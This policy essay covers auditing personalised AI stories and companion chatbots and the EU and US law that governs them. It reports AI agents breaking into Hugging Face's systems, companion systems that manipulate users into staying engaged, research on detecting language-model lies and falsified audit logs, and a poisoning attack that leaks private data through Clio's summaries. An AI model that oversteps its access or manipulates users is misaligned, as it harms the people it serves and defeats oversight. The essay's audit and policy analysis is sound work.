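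Auditors can also ask people to donate records of what they have already seen. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 paid volunteers in the United States, with more than 1.1 million prompts in about 395,000 conversations. Those conversations outnumber the 150,000 sessions in the calculation above, but that calculation assumed independent sessions. Conversations by the same person tend to resemble each other, and a 2% group would include about 53 of these volunteers.

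People who donate their chats for research also differ from those who refuse. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) studied chats that Character.AI users exported with a browser extension, which let them redact passages on their own computers first. The 237 donors disclosed more about themselves to the chatbots than people who refused, and used the chatbots less intensely. Each extra point on the intensity measure was associated with about 43% lower odds of donating. This is a problem for audits of engagement, which most need to include heavy users.

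Existing collections are also a poor fit for fiction. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) began with 553 donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI and kept 145, after removing short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. This suited a study of vulnerable people's conversations, but an auditor of stories would want that role-play. The transcripts also lacked each character's settings, so nobody could tell whether a bad reply came from the company's model or from whoever had written the character.

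Long records of ordinary use are valuable because they include situations that auditors rarely think to script. *RealCompanion* (2026) contains 27,218 messages between ten people and a companion app over 430 days of use. The companion spoke first on 217 of those days, slightly more often than the person did. An audit in which the simulated user always starts the conversation would miss how the companion opens conversations, which it did on about half of the days, including any attempt to draw the person back.

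### What company logs can show

The company itself has the largest sample. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of the four of whom work for Anthropic, used an automated tool called Clio to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They did not read the raw text. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common of the severe problems, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At that rate, an outsider with 3,000 sessions would expect to see fewer than three cases, while a company with 1.5 million can have hundreds and look for patterns in them.

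In a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average. So a company that waits for complaints will probably miss many of the cases it should worry about.

Even this study couldn't detect harm that builds up over many conversations with the same person, because privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to one conversation at a time. They also mostly measured whether a conversation might harm someone, such as by misleading them, rather than whether it did, because the logs usually don't show what people do afterwards.

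### When the judges disagree

Auditors with thousands of transcripts usually need another language model to score them. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the score depends on the choice of judge. A simulated user held 120 six-turn conversations with each of three AI systems, and three judges assessed how many of the conversations were free of deception.

| Judge | Score for GPT-5.5 | Score for Opus 4.7 | Score for Grok 4.3 |
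|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

The three judges read the same transcripts and used the same ten written criteria, but no two ranked the systems in the same order. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked itself first. Judges that gave similar totals often flagged different conversations. For example, GPT-5.5 gave itself 82% and Opus 4.7 gave it 80%, but they both flagged only ten of the 36 transcripts that at least one of them flagged.

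Replacing the model that played the user also changed the result, raising GPT-5.5's score from 82% to above 90%. Telling the judge to flag only unambiguous evidence raised it above 90% too. Repeating the conversations with nothing changed gave scores between 82% and 87%, so differences of a few points mean little. A company could get a good score by choosing the most favourable of several defensible methods.

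Judging fiction should be harder than judging deception, which is at least partly a matter of fact. *NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) evaluates interactive stories similar to *Low Water*. Its system turns a person's description of their mood into a story with a cast, a plot and choices, and adapts the story as the person responds. Nine language models each wrote for the same eight simulated people. Three AI judges each scored all 72 episodes from one to five, and their average scores were 1.97, 3.22 and 3.58.

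The gaps between the judges' scores were roughly constant, so most of the disagreement was about how strict to be. All three judges ranked the same two models at or near the top and differed mainly about the middle. A fixed pass mark would still be almost meaningless, because nearly everything might pass with one judge and fail with another. Comparing two versions of a story with the same judge is much safer, because the judge's strictness affects both.

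The averages also hid failures for particular people. Claude Opus 4.6 came second overall with an average of 3.48 for story quality, but its episodes ranged from 1.38 to 4.52 depending on the persona. Across all models, the hardest persona was an exhausted new mother who was tired of people telling her to enjoy this time, and the easiest was a composer with a creative block. Weak episodes were often fluent but ignored what the person was resisting. The scores measure quality rather than harm, though a cheerfully reassuring story could be both bad and harmful for somebody in distress.

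Twelve people also tried the system with their own experiences and rated the results. They agreed with the AI judges on the best two models but not on those in the middle. Their ratings were most consistently higher than the judges' on whether they would want to use the system again. AI judges that read transcripts may therefore underestimate how strongly a story draws people back, which an audit of engagement needs to measure.

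### More sessions or deeper access

Companies resist giving outsiders access to the inside of their models, so it matters how much that access would help an audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small programs to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied how much of a model each program could access, how many queries it could make, and how large the program was.

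- **Measuring unequal treatment.** The auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing program was reasonably large, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.
- **Catching falsified evidence.** Goyal and colleagues call this "manipulation", but they mean a developer deceiving the auditor, not a system manipulating its users. The developer secretly answers a query with the model's response to a different input. With outputs alone, the auditor did no better than a coin toss, however many queries it made.
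- **Detecting lies by language models.** The auditor did slightly better with 100 transcripts and one internal layer of the model than with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. With both it did better still.

For the last two tasks, the auditor's score is how often it would rate a random bad answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For falsified evidence, the average score rose from 0.50 to roughly 0.69 as the auditor got more access to the model's internals. For lies, it reached 0.99 with full access and the most data, but fell to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the auditor hadn't trained on.

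The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, so the numbers won't transfer to a storytelling system, though the reasoning might. An outsider with enough sessions could find out whether lonely readers get more frightening endings than other readers by comparing average outputs, without seeing inside the model. But more sessions alone may never show whether the logs a company hands over are real, so an auditor who relies on those logs should insist on some way to verify them.

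### Records that would make a story checkable

The most useful remedy is a session log, the full record of what one user saw and did, with the settings that produced it. For an episode of *Low Water*, it should include:

- the text on the screen and the reader's responses
- the user model and the memories that went into the prompt
- the versions of the writing model and the scorer
- every continuation that the system considered, with its score and any sponsor's bonus.

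If the log includes the rejected continuations, an auditor can repeat the selection step exactly, even if the writing model would never produce the same sentences again. Outsiders could then run the earlier test for a sponsor's influence. They could also delete "lives alone" and check whether the system selects a different scene. Huang and colleagues already record every language model call, memory update and plot intervention in their story system, so this kind of logging needs no unusual technology. It also takes little storage, since five versions of a ten-minute episode come to about 12,500 words, or less than 30 megabytes per reader over a year of nightly episodes.

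Repeating the selection step misses part of the user model's effect, because the user model also shapes which continuations the system writes. If all five candidates feature a lonely man, the selected one will too, even if the auditor deletes the label before selection. To separate the label's effect from chance, the auditor would have to alter the user model and generate new candidates many times.

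To give examiners a common text to inspect, the system could also write a non-personalised reference version of each scene, using an empty user model and starting from the same point in the plot. Examiners could rate the reference story much as they rate a film, then check how far individual readers' versions depart from it. But departures are the purpose of the product, and most will be as harmless as Victor's tide tables. Comparing Dana's story with the reference also won't reveal a fault they share, such as a scorer that favours cliffhangers for everyone.

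Comparing matched users is better suited to slow harm. The auditor takes readers who behave alike but differ in one trait, then counts how often each group gets a certain kind of scene. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that Pell is alone and frightened in 50% of episodes for one group and 30% for the other. The auditor needs only about 93 independent episodes per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Episodes for the same reader aren't independent, so the real number would be higher, but still far below 150,000. The auditor has to decide in advance which scenes to count, such as lonely ones, and asking readers like Dana what they have noticed would be a sensible way to choose.

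Outside researchers could run these comparisons in a secure facility, where they can query the logs but can't take them away. How useful this is depends on the terms of access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Researchers auditing a serial would need to choose their own questions and run altered versions of a story, not just read a selection of past stories.

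The practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed wanted audit records to show what auditors covered, how they produced each finding, and whether others could reproduce a failure after the company claimed to have fixed it. Given the results of Fogliato and colleagues, the record should also name the judge, the simulated user and the standard of evidence.

### When the log is the danger

An obvious objection to keeping these logs is that they would be the most revealing records a storytelling company could hold. They would include Dana's typed replies, the system's guesses about her and the scenes it considered using on her. Private fiction can leak, as the case of *AI Dungeon* has already shown, and a company could avoid that risk by deleting everything after each episode.

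Private information can leak even when names are removed or conversations are summarised. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack on Clio, the tool that Sharma and colleagues used. Clio extracts the main points of each conversation, groups similar conversations and shows analysts only a summary of each group. The attackers planted conversations designed to be grouped with a target's, then read the group's summary. They recovered private information from 39% of the target chats in one test, and in the worst case they identified the disease of 71% of target users. Clio's language model had instructions to leave out identifying details, but ages, genders and symptoms still got through.

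The objection is a strong argument against keeping every log forever, but not against keeping some. The system already needs much of this information to write the next episode, so the extra risk comes mainly from keeping it longer and letting more people see it. Without any records, Dana can't prove what the story contained, and the company can say she imagined it.

Keeping only a sample would reduce the risk. Suppose *Low Water* runs 100,000 sessions a night and stores a random 1% of them in full, or 1,000 logs. Auditors could then find a fault that affects one session in 1,000 within about three nights. If the fault occurs at that rate only in a group that accounts for 2% of sessions, they would need about 150 nights. They could delete each night's logs after checking them, since finding a single gory scene doesn't require the older ones.

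Auditors do need older sessions to detect slow harm, and a random sample of sessions would break up every reader's history. The company could instead follow a panel of 1,000 volunteers for several months. Only about 20 of them would belong to the 2% group, but auditors would see all of their sessions from that period. Heavy readers may refuse to join, as they did when researchers asked for donated chats, so the company should pay the panel well and deliberately recruit more heavy readers.

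Another option is to keep the log on Dana's phone and let her decide whether to share it. The company would store only a fingerprint of each session, a short code computed from the log that changes if anyone edits it. If she complained, an investigator could use the fingerprint to check that neither she nor the company had altered the log since the session, but not that the company had recorded the scores honestly. The log would still be at risk from anyone who could unlock her phone. The log would also help only if she suspected something, and readers who are enjoying a story that harms them have little reason to complain.

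## What consumer and AI law requires of these stories

A regulator can act without a complaint from Dana, but only if the company has broken a rule. Neither the EU nor the United States seems to have a law written for adaptive stories, so a case against *Low Water* would have to rely on general rules about selling, advertising, AI and defective products. Suppose the company now sells chapters of the serial across the EU for €2 each and also has American readers.

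| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Most relevant to |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (manipulation and exploitation) | Applies since February 2, 2025 | Pell's plea |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (AI labelling) | Applies since August 2, 2026, with a later date for one duty | Generated voices and pictures |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Pell's plea and the tea |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on November 11, 2026 | Endings that keep people reading |
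| EU KIDS Act | Proposed on September 17, 2026 | Moss the otter |
| EU Product Liability Directive of 2024 | Covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026 | Injury to a reader |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | In force | The tea |
| New York and California companion-chatbot laws | In force since November 5, 2025 and January 1, 2026 | Typed conversations with Pell |

### The ban on manipulative AI

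Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative systems outright. The European Commission published guidelines on it in February 2025, which set out four conditions:

1. A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
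4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes, but national regulators will probably follow them.

*Low Water* clearly meets the first condition, and the loneliness version may well meet the second. The guidelines cover systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it, for example because their training rewarded it, so the company couldn't defend Pell's plea just by showing that no employee wrote it. It would have a better defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions. The ban can also apply when people notice the influence but can't resist it, so telling users "we wrote this ending because you seem lonely" wouldn't necessarily make the plea lawful.

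The third condition is harder to prove because it depends on what Dana would have done otherwise. In the invented figures used earlier, Dana goes on to the next chapter 79% of the time after the plea, 70% after the locked door and 35% after Pell names the culprit. If the system used the plea every night for a year, she would buy about 33 more chapters (€66) than with the locked door, or about 161 more (€321) than with naming the culprit. A regulator would need to see the continuations the system rejected to know which comparison is right, and the company may not have kept them.

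Even €321 may not be significant harm. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the guidelines' factors for judging this, which include how severe and reversible the harm is, how it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Psychological harm counts too, and the regulator can act before it happens. But evidence of such harm is limited. In a month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The guidelines also say the ban should be read narrowly, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

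Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also applies only where there is material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. Moss's listeners would qualify as vulnerable because of their age, but Dana probably wouldn't. Under the guidelines, loneliness falls outside this ban because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it could fall under Article 5(1)(a).

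Personalising a story or an advertisement is not unlawful in itself. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, and the legal blog Inside Privacy discusses how the guidelines apply this exclusion to personalised advertising. The suspense version of *Low Water* should therefore be lawful. There seems to be no published decision applying either ban to a story.

### Unfair selling and the average consumer

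The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive looks more promising for Dana because it doesn't require significant harm. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. Regulators don't have to prove that anybody bought something because of the practice.

However, they normally judge the likely effect on the average consumer, whom EU law takes to be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This test works badly when a system shows a scene only to the few people it affects. In the earlier example, the average reader reads on 42% of the time after Pell's plea and 41% after she names the culprit, so the plea has almost no effect by that standard, even though it more than doubles the chance that Dana reads on.

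The directive has a separate standard for groups who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, but loneliness is none of these. However, the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive allows regulators to judge a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the person who received it. Its AI Act guidelines similarly allow regulators to examine the effect on specific individuals when the average is hard to use. Neither document binds a court. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Compass Banca* (2024) that even an average consumer can have cognitive biases, so the average-consumer standard is less idealised than it sounds.

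The directive's rules on aggressive practices could also apply. One relevant factor is whether a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgement. A user model that contains "lives alone" would help to prove what the company knew, but not that Dana's loneliness was serious enough to impair judgement. The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, including telling consumers that the trader's livelihood depends on a purchase. Pell's plea is similar, but it differs because Pell is not the trader.

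Britain replaced its version of these rules in April 2025. The new law lists people's circumstances as a possible source of vulnerability, which fits Dana's case better. It also lets the competition regulator fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Taking a few extra dollars from each of a million readers could therefore count, even if no reader lost enough to meet the AI Act's harm threshold.

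### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would repeal the directive and re-enact most of it as a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The rules probably won't affect *Low Water* before 2028.

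The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would be most useful for stories tuned to keep people reading. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the proposal's clarification that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". Even if the next chapter were free and Dana lost only an hour's sleep because of Pell's plea, the law could still apply.

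*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act are the first EU proposals to use "addictive design" in their operative text. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Companies would mainly have to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered turning them off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves too much to users and could repeat the failure of cookie banners.

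A switch for autoplay is easy to provide, but it is less clear whether a cliffhanger is a "feature" at all. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the rule as covering features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or that foreseeably do so. A scorer trained on whether readers return the next day might fit that description better than any single ending. Requiring a switch that turns off the scorer would probably change *Low Water* more than any other rule in the proposal.

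ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that "compulsive" and "excessive" use could describe any engaging medium, including books and television, and that the Commission has no clinical evidence of addiction. The comparison with books would be a strong objection to a ban on cliffhangers, but it is a weaker objection to an off switch, because readers who enjoy cliffhangers can leave them on.

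The proposal may help vulnerable adults less than it seems. It would replace "infirmity" with "disability" and extend protection to any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that vulnerability online depends on the situation, and that exhaustion or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure. But someone who feels lonely for an evening might not meet the proposal's high threshold.

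Sponsors could also still target readers in some ways. The proposal bans advertising based on profiling if it uses sensitive data, such as health data, or targets people the trader is reasonably certain are minors. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment also covered advertising that exploits vulnerabilities more generally, but the relevant article omits this. Corran could still ask to reach lonely readers, unless their loneliness counted as health data or the general ban on manipulative interfaces applied.

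The KIDS Act would go further for children. According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, AI companions open to minors could not simulate relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. By default, they also couldn't reuse information from a child's earlier conversations, except for safety. If Moss the otter counts as a companion, the rule, read literally, would stop it from resuming last night's mystery where the child left off, unless someone changed the default. Roeingh adds that the proposal doesn't expressly address training, which is when a scorer would learn that a clingy otter keeps children listening.

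### What the company must disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act contains three duties that matter for stories:

- **Telling people they are dealing with AI.** The provider must design the system to do this unless it is already obvious. Readers who type to Pell presumably know, but a three-year-old talking to Moss may not.
- **Marking generated content.** Text, sound, pictures and video must carry a mark that software can read. Systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), so this duty now covers old and new systems alike.
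- **Labelling deep fakes.** Whoever deploys a system to make realistic but false pictures, sound or video must disclose this visibly or audibly.

Dana would not learn from any of these notices that Corran pays for the flask. Most of the visible labelling also does not apply to a written mystery, because text is not a deep fake under the Act and the separate rule for published text covers only text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest.

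An audio or illustrated version would need more care. According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission's criteria for a deep fake are that the content must noticeably resemble a person, object, place, entity or event that exists or could plausibly exist, and that its likely audience must be liable to take it as authentic. Few people would think Pell is a real detective, but if the company cloned an actor's voice for her, listeners might think the actor had recorded the lines.

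For deep fakes in evidently fictional works, the company only has to disclose that they exist, in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. A notice before the episode might be enough. But according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Commission reads this exception strictly and sets a lower threshold for what counts as a deep fake when the audience includes children. Evidently fantastical content, which should include a talking otter, is outside the definition.

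Product images create a legal risk for sponsored stories. One example of a deep fake in the guidelines, quoted by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, is an AI-generated picture that could mislead people about a real product's appearance or characteristics. If an illustrated episode showed Corran's tins as larger than they are, the fictional setting might not excuse it.

Advertising law deals with sponsorship more directly. The EU's E-Commerce Directive requires online commercial communications to be clearly identifiable as such, and the company behind them to be clearly identifiable too. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also bans editorial content in the media that a trader has paid for, unless the payment is made clear to consumers. It is uncertain whether a generated story counts as editorial content, but a secret payment would be hard to defend under either rule.

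European broadcasting law has the most detailed rules on product placement, though they apply only to audiovisual services, and an individually generated animation may not count as a programme. Viewers must see a notice at the start and end. The placement must not give the product undue prominence or directly encourage people to buy it, and the sponsor must not compromise the service's editorial independence. Under these rules, a notice could make the flask lawful, but Pell couldn't answer "What's in it?" with a sales pitch. A scoring bonus that makes the system choose a worse scene because it contains tea would look very much like a loss of editorial independence. Children's programmes can't contain placements at all, so Moss couldn't drink Corran cocoa.

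American law is less strict. The FTC treats an advertisement as deceptive if its format misleads consumers about its commercial nature in a way that affects their choices. But in 2005 its staff declined to recommend mandatory disclosure of product placement on television, partly because placements usually make few factual claims about a product. The FTC's endorsement guides also don't treat an obviously fictional scene in an advertisement as an endorsement. Both points help Corran while the flask is just an object in Pell's hand, but much less once Dana asks about the tea and Pell claims it helps people sleep.

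### Companion-chatbot laws

New York's law requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours. The law covers systems that remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. It might cover *Low Water* if Pell often asks Dana whether she has ever lost anyone. Even then, a reader of ten-minute episodes would rarely see the three-hour reminder.

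California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm. They must also remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

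The California law exempts video game characters only if they can't discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or topics unrelated to the game. A detective who will talk about anything is not exempt, but one limited to menu choices about the harbour log probably is, if *Low Water* counts as a game.

Neither law stops a company from choosing scenes by how well they retain readers. Both would let Pell ask Dana to stay, as long as Dana knew Pell was software and the company had its suicide protocol. A narrower Utah law bars mental-health chatbots from promoting a product in conversation without identifying the advertisement and disclosing the business relationship. A similar rule for fictional characters would cover Pell and the tea.

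### Who can demand evidence

National market surveillance authorities usually enforce the AI Act's ban on manipulation. They can open a case themselves or act on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. EU product rules let them demand documents and data, inspect premises and obtain samples under a cover identity. An undercover subscription would only show how the stories adapt to another simulated reader, so the power to demand the company's own records matters more.

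That power applies only to records that exist. The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, which generally don't include entertainment, so the company can delete every rejected continuation after each episode without breaching the logging rule. A version that inferred sadness from a listener's voice could count as high-risk because it would recognise emotions from biometric data. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments in July delayed many high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028.

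The same amendments extended the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, broadly to cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If *Low Water* runs on another company's model, national authorities would still supervise the serial. The Commission could request documents from the model's maker and evaluate the model, but neither step would reveal much about a scorer that the story company trained itself.

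Consumer authorities can demand information and make test purchases. The Digital Fairness Act, together with a proposed law on cross-border enforcement, would let the Commission investigate widespread infringements itself and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The strongest transparency rules are in the Digital Services Act, but they probably don't cover *Low Water*. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information supplied by its users and spreads it to the public at their request. A serial that writes a private scene for one reader does not do this. If readers could publish their own characters or episodes, that part of the service might become a platform and face rules on advertising and interface design. Outside researchers have a right to request data only from the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An adaptive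 story can therefore fall outside the law's main system for auditing social media feeds, even if it is more personal than a feed.

Dana can request her own data under data-protection law. If she sues over an injury and presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the new Product Liability Directive also allows a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective, though the company can try to rebut that presumption.

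### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading American case on who is liable concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who spent months talking to Character.AI chatbots, including one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became withdrawn and dependent on the app. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after an exchange in which the Daenerys chatbot asked him to come home to it.

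Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. She argued that the app was a defective product and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers. She also alleged negligence and deceptive trade practices. She included Google because of its links to the company's founders and technology.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. Character Technologies argued that its characters' words were protected speech, like dialogue in a film or video game, and that holding the company liable would violate users' right to receive that speech. It also argued that the app was not a product under product liability law, since courts have generally refused to apply that law to the ideas in books, films and games.

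In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that the company could assert its users' free-speech rights, but left open whether the chatbot's output was speech, saying she was "not prepared to hold" that it was at that stage. In her view, the company had compared its chatbots to other media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expression.

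The judge ruled that Garcia could pursue product liability claims about defects in the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages or to let them exclude indecent content, but not about the ideas in its conversations. The judge also let the claims that Google had supplied a component and aided its partner's wrongdoing proceed, but dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

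This distinction works well for age checks but is harder to apply to the selection step. Pell's plea is fiction, but the decision to reward scenes that sell more chapters is a design choice made before the plea existed. Garcia's side of the argument suggests suing over the reward. The company would reply that the claim is really about the words, because the reward can only hurt anyone through the words it selects.

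In January 2026, the parties in Garcia's case told the court that they had agreed to settle, as had families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not publish the terms. The settlement left open whether the output was speech, whether the app was defective, whether it caused the death and whether Google was responsible. The May order remains useful to future claimants, but it doesn't bind other courts, and it did not address section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for content supplied by others. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026.

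The EU's new product liability rules make a similar distinction. They treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological harm, but their preamble excludes the content of digital files such as e-books. A claimant would again have to show that the system was defective, not the story. The rules don't compensate for purely financial loss, so readers would have to rely on consumer law for that.

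### The free-speech objection

The argument for protecting these stories as free speech is stronger than the order in *Garcia* might suggest. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. California had argued that games were different because players take part in the action. The Court replied that interactive stories were nothing new, and cited a choose-your-own-adventure book from 1969. By that reasoning, fiction shouldn't lose protection because readers can talk to its characters.

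It is also hard to regulate emotional manipulation without judging fiction by what it makes people feel, as censors have often judged novels. A company that risks losing 7% of its turnover may remove every scene in which a frightened character needs somebody, including scenes that readers value most, rather than only the pleas used to sell chapters. One *AI Dungeon* player used the game to deal with childhood abuse, and a cautious filter could easily block stories like theirs.

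European law allows proportionate limits on expression, so free-speech objections have less force there than in the United States. American courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require plain factual disclosures in advertising, so a rule requiring stories to name their sponsors would be easier to defend than a ban on a kind of scene. Restrictions on using reader data would be harder to defend. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down limits on using doctors' prescription records for marketing, and a company could bring a similar challenge to a rule against selecting scenes with a user model.

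First Amendment protection may depend largely on who, if anyone, makes the expressive choice. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own editorial standards as expression, but expressly declined to address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A scorer trained purely on purchases resembles those feeds, because nobody at the company has decided that lonely detectives make better fiction. A law restricting this kind of scoring would still let the company write Pell's plea and show it to every reader.
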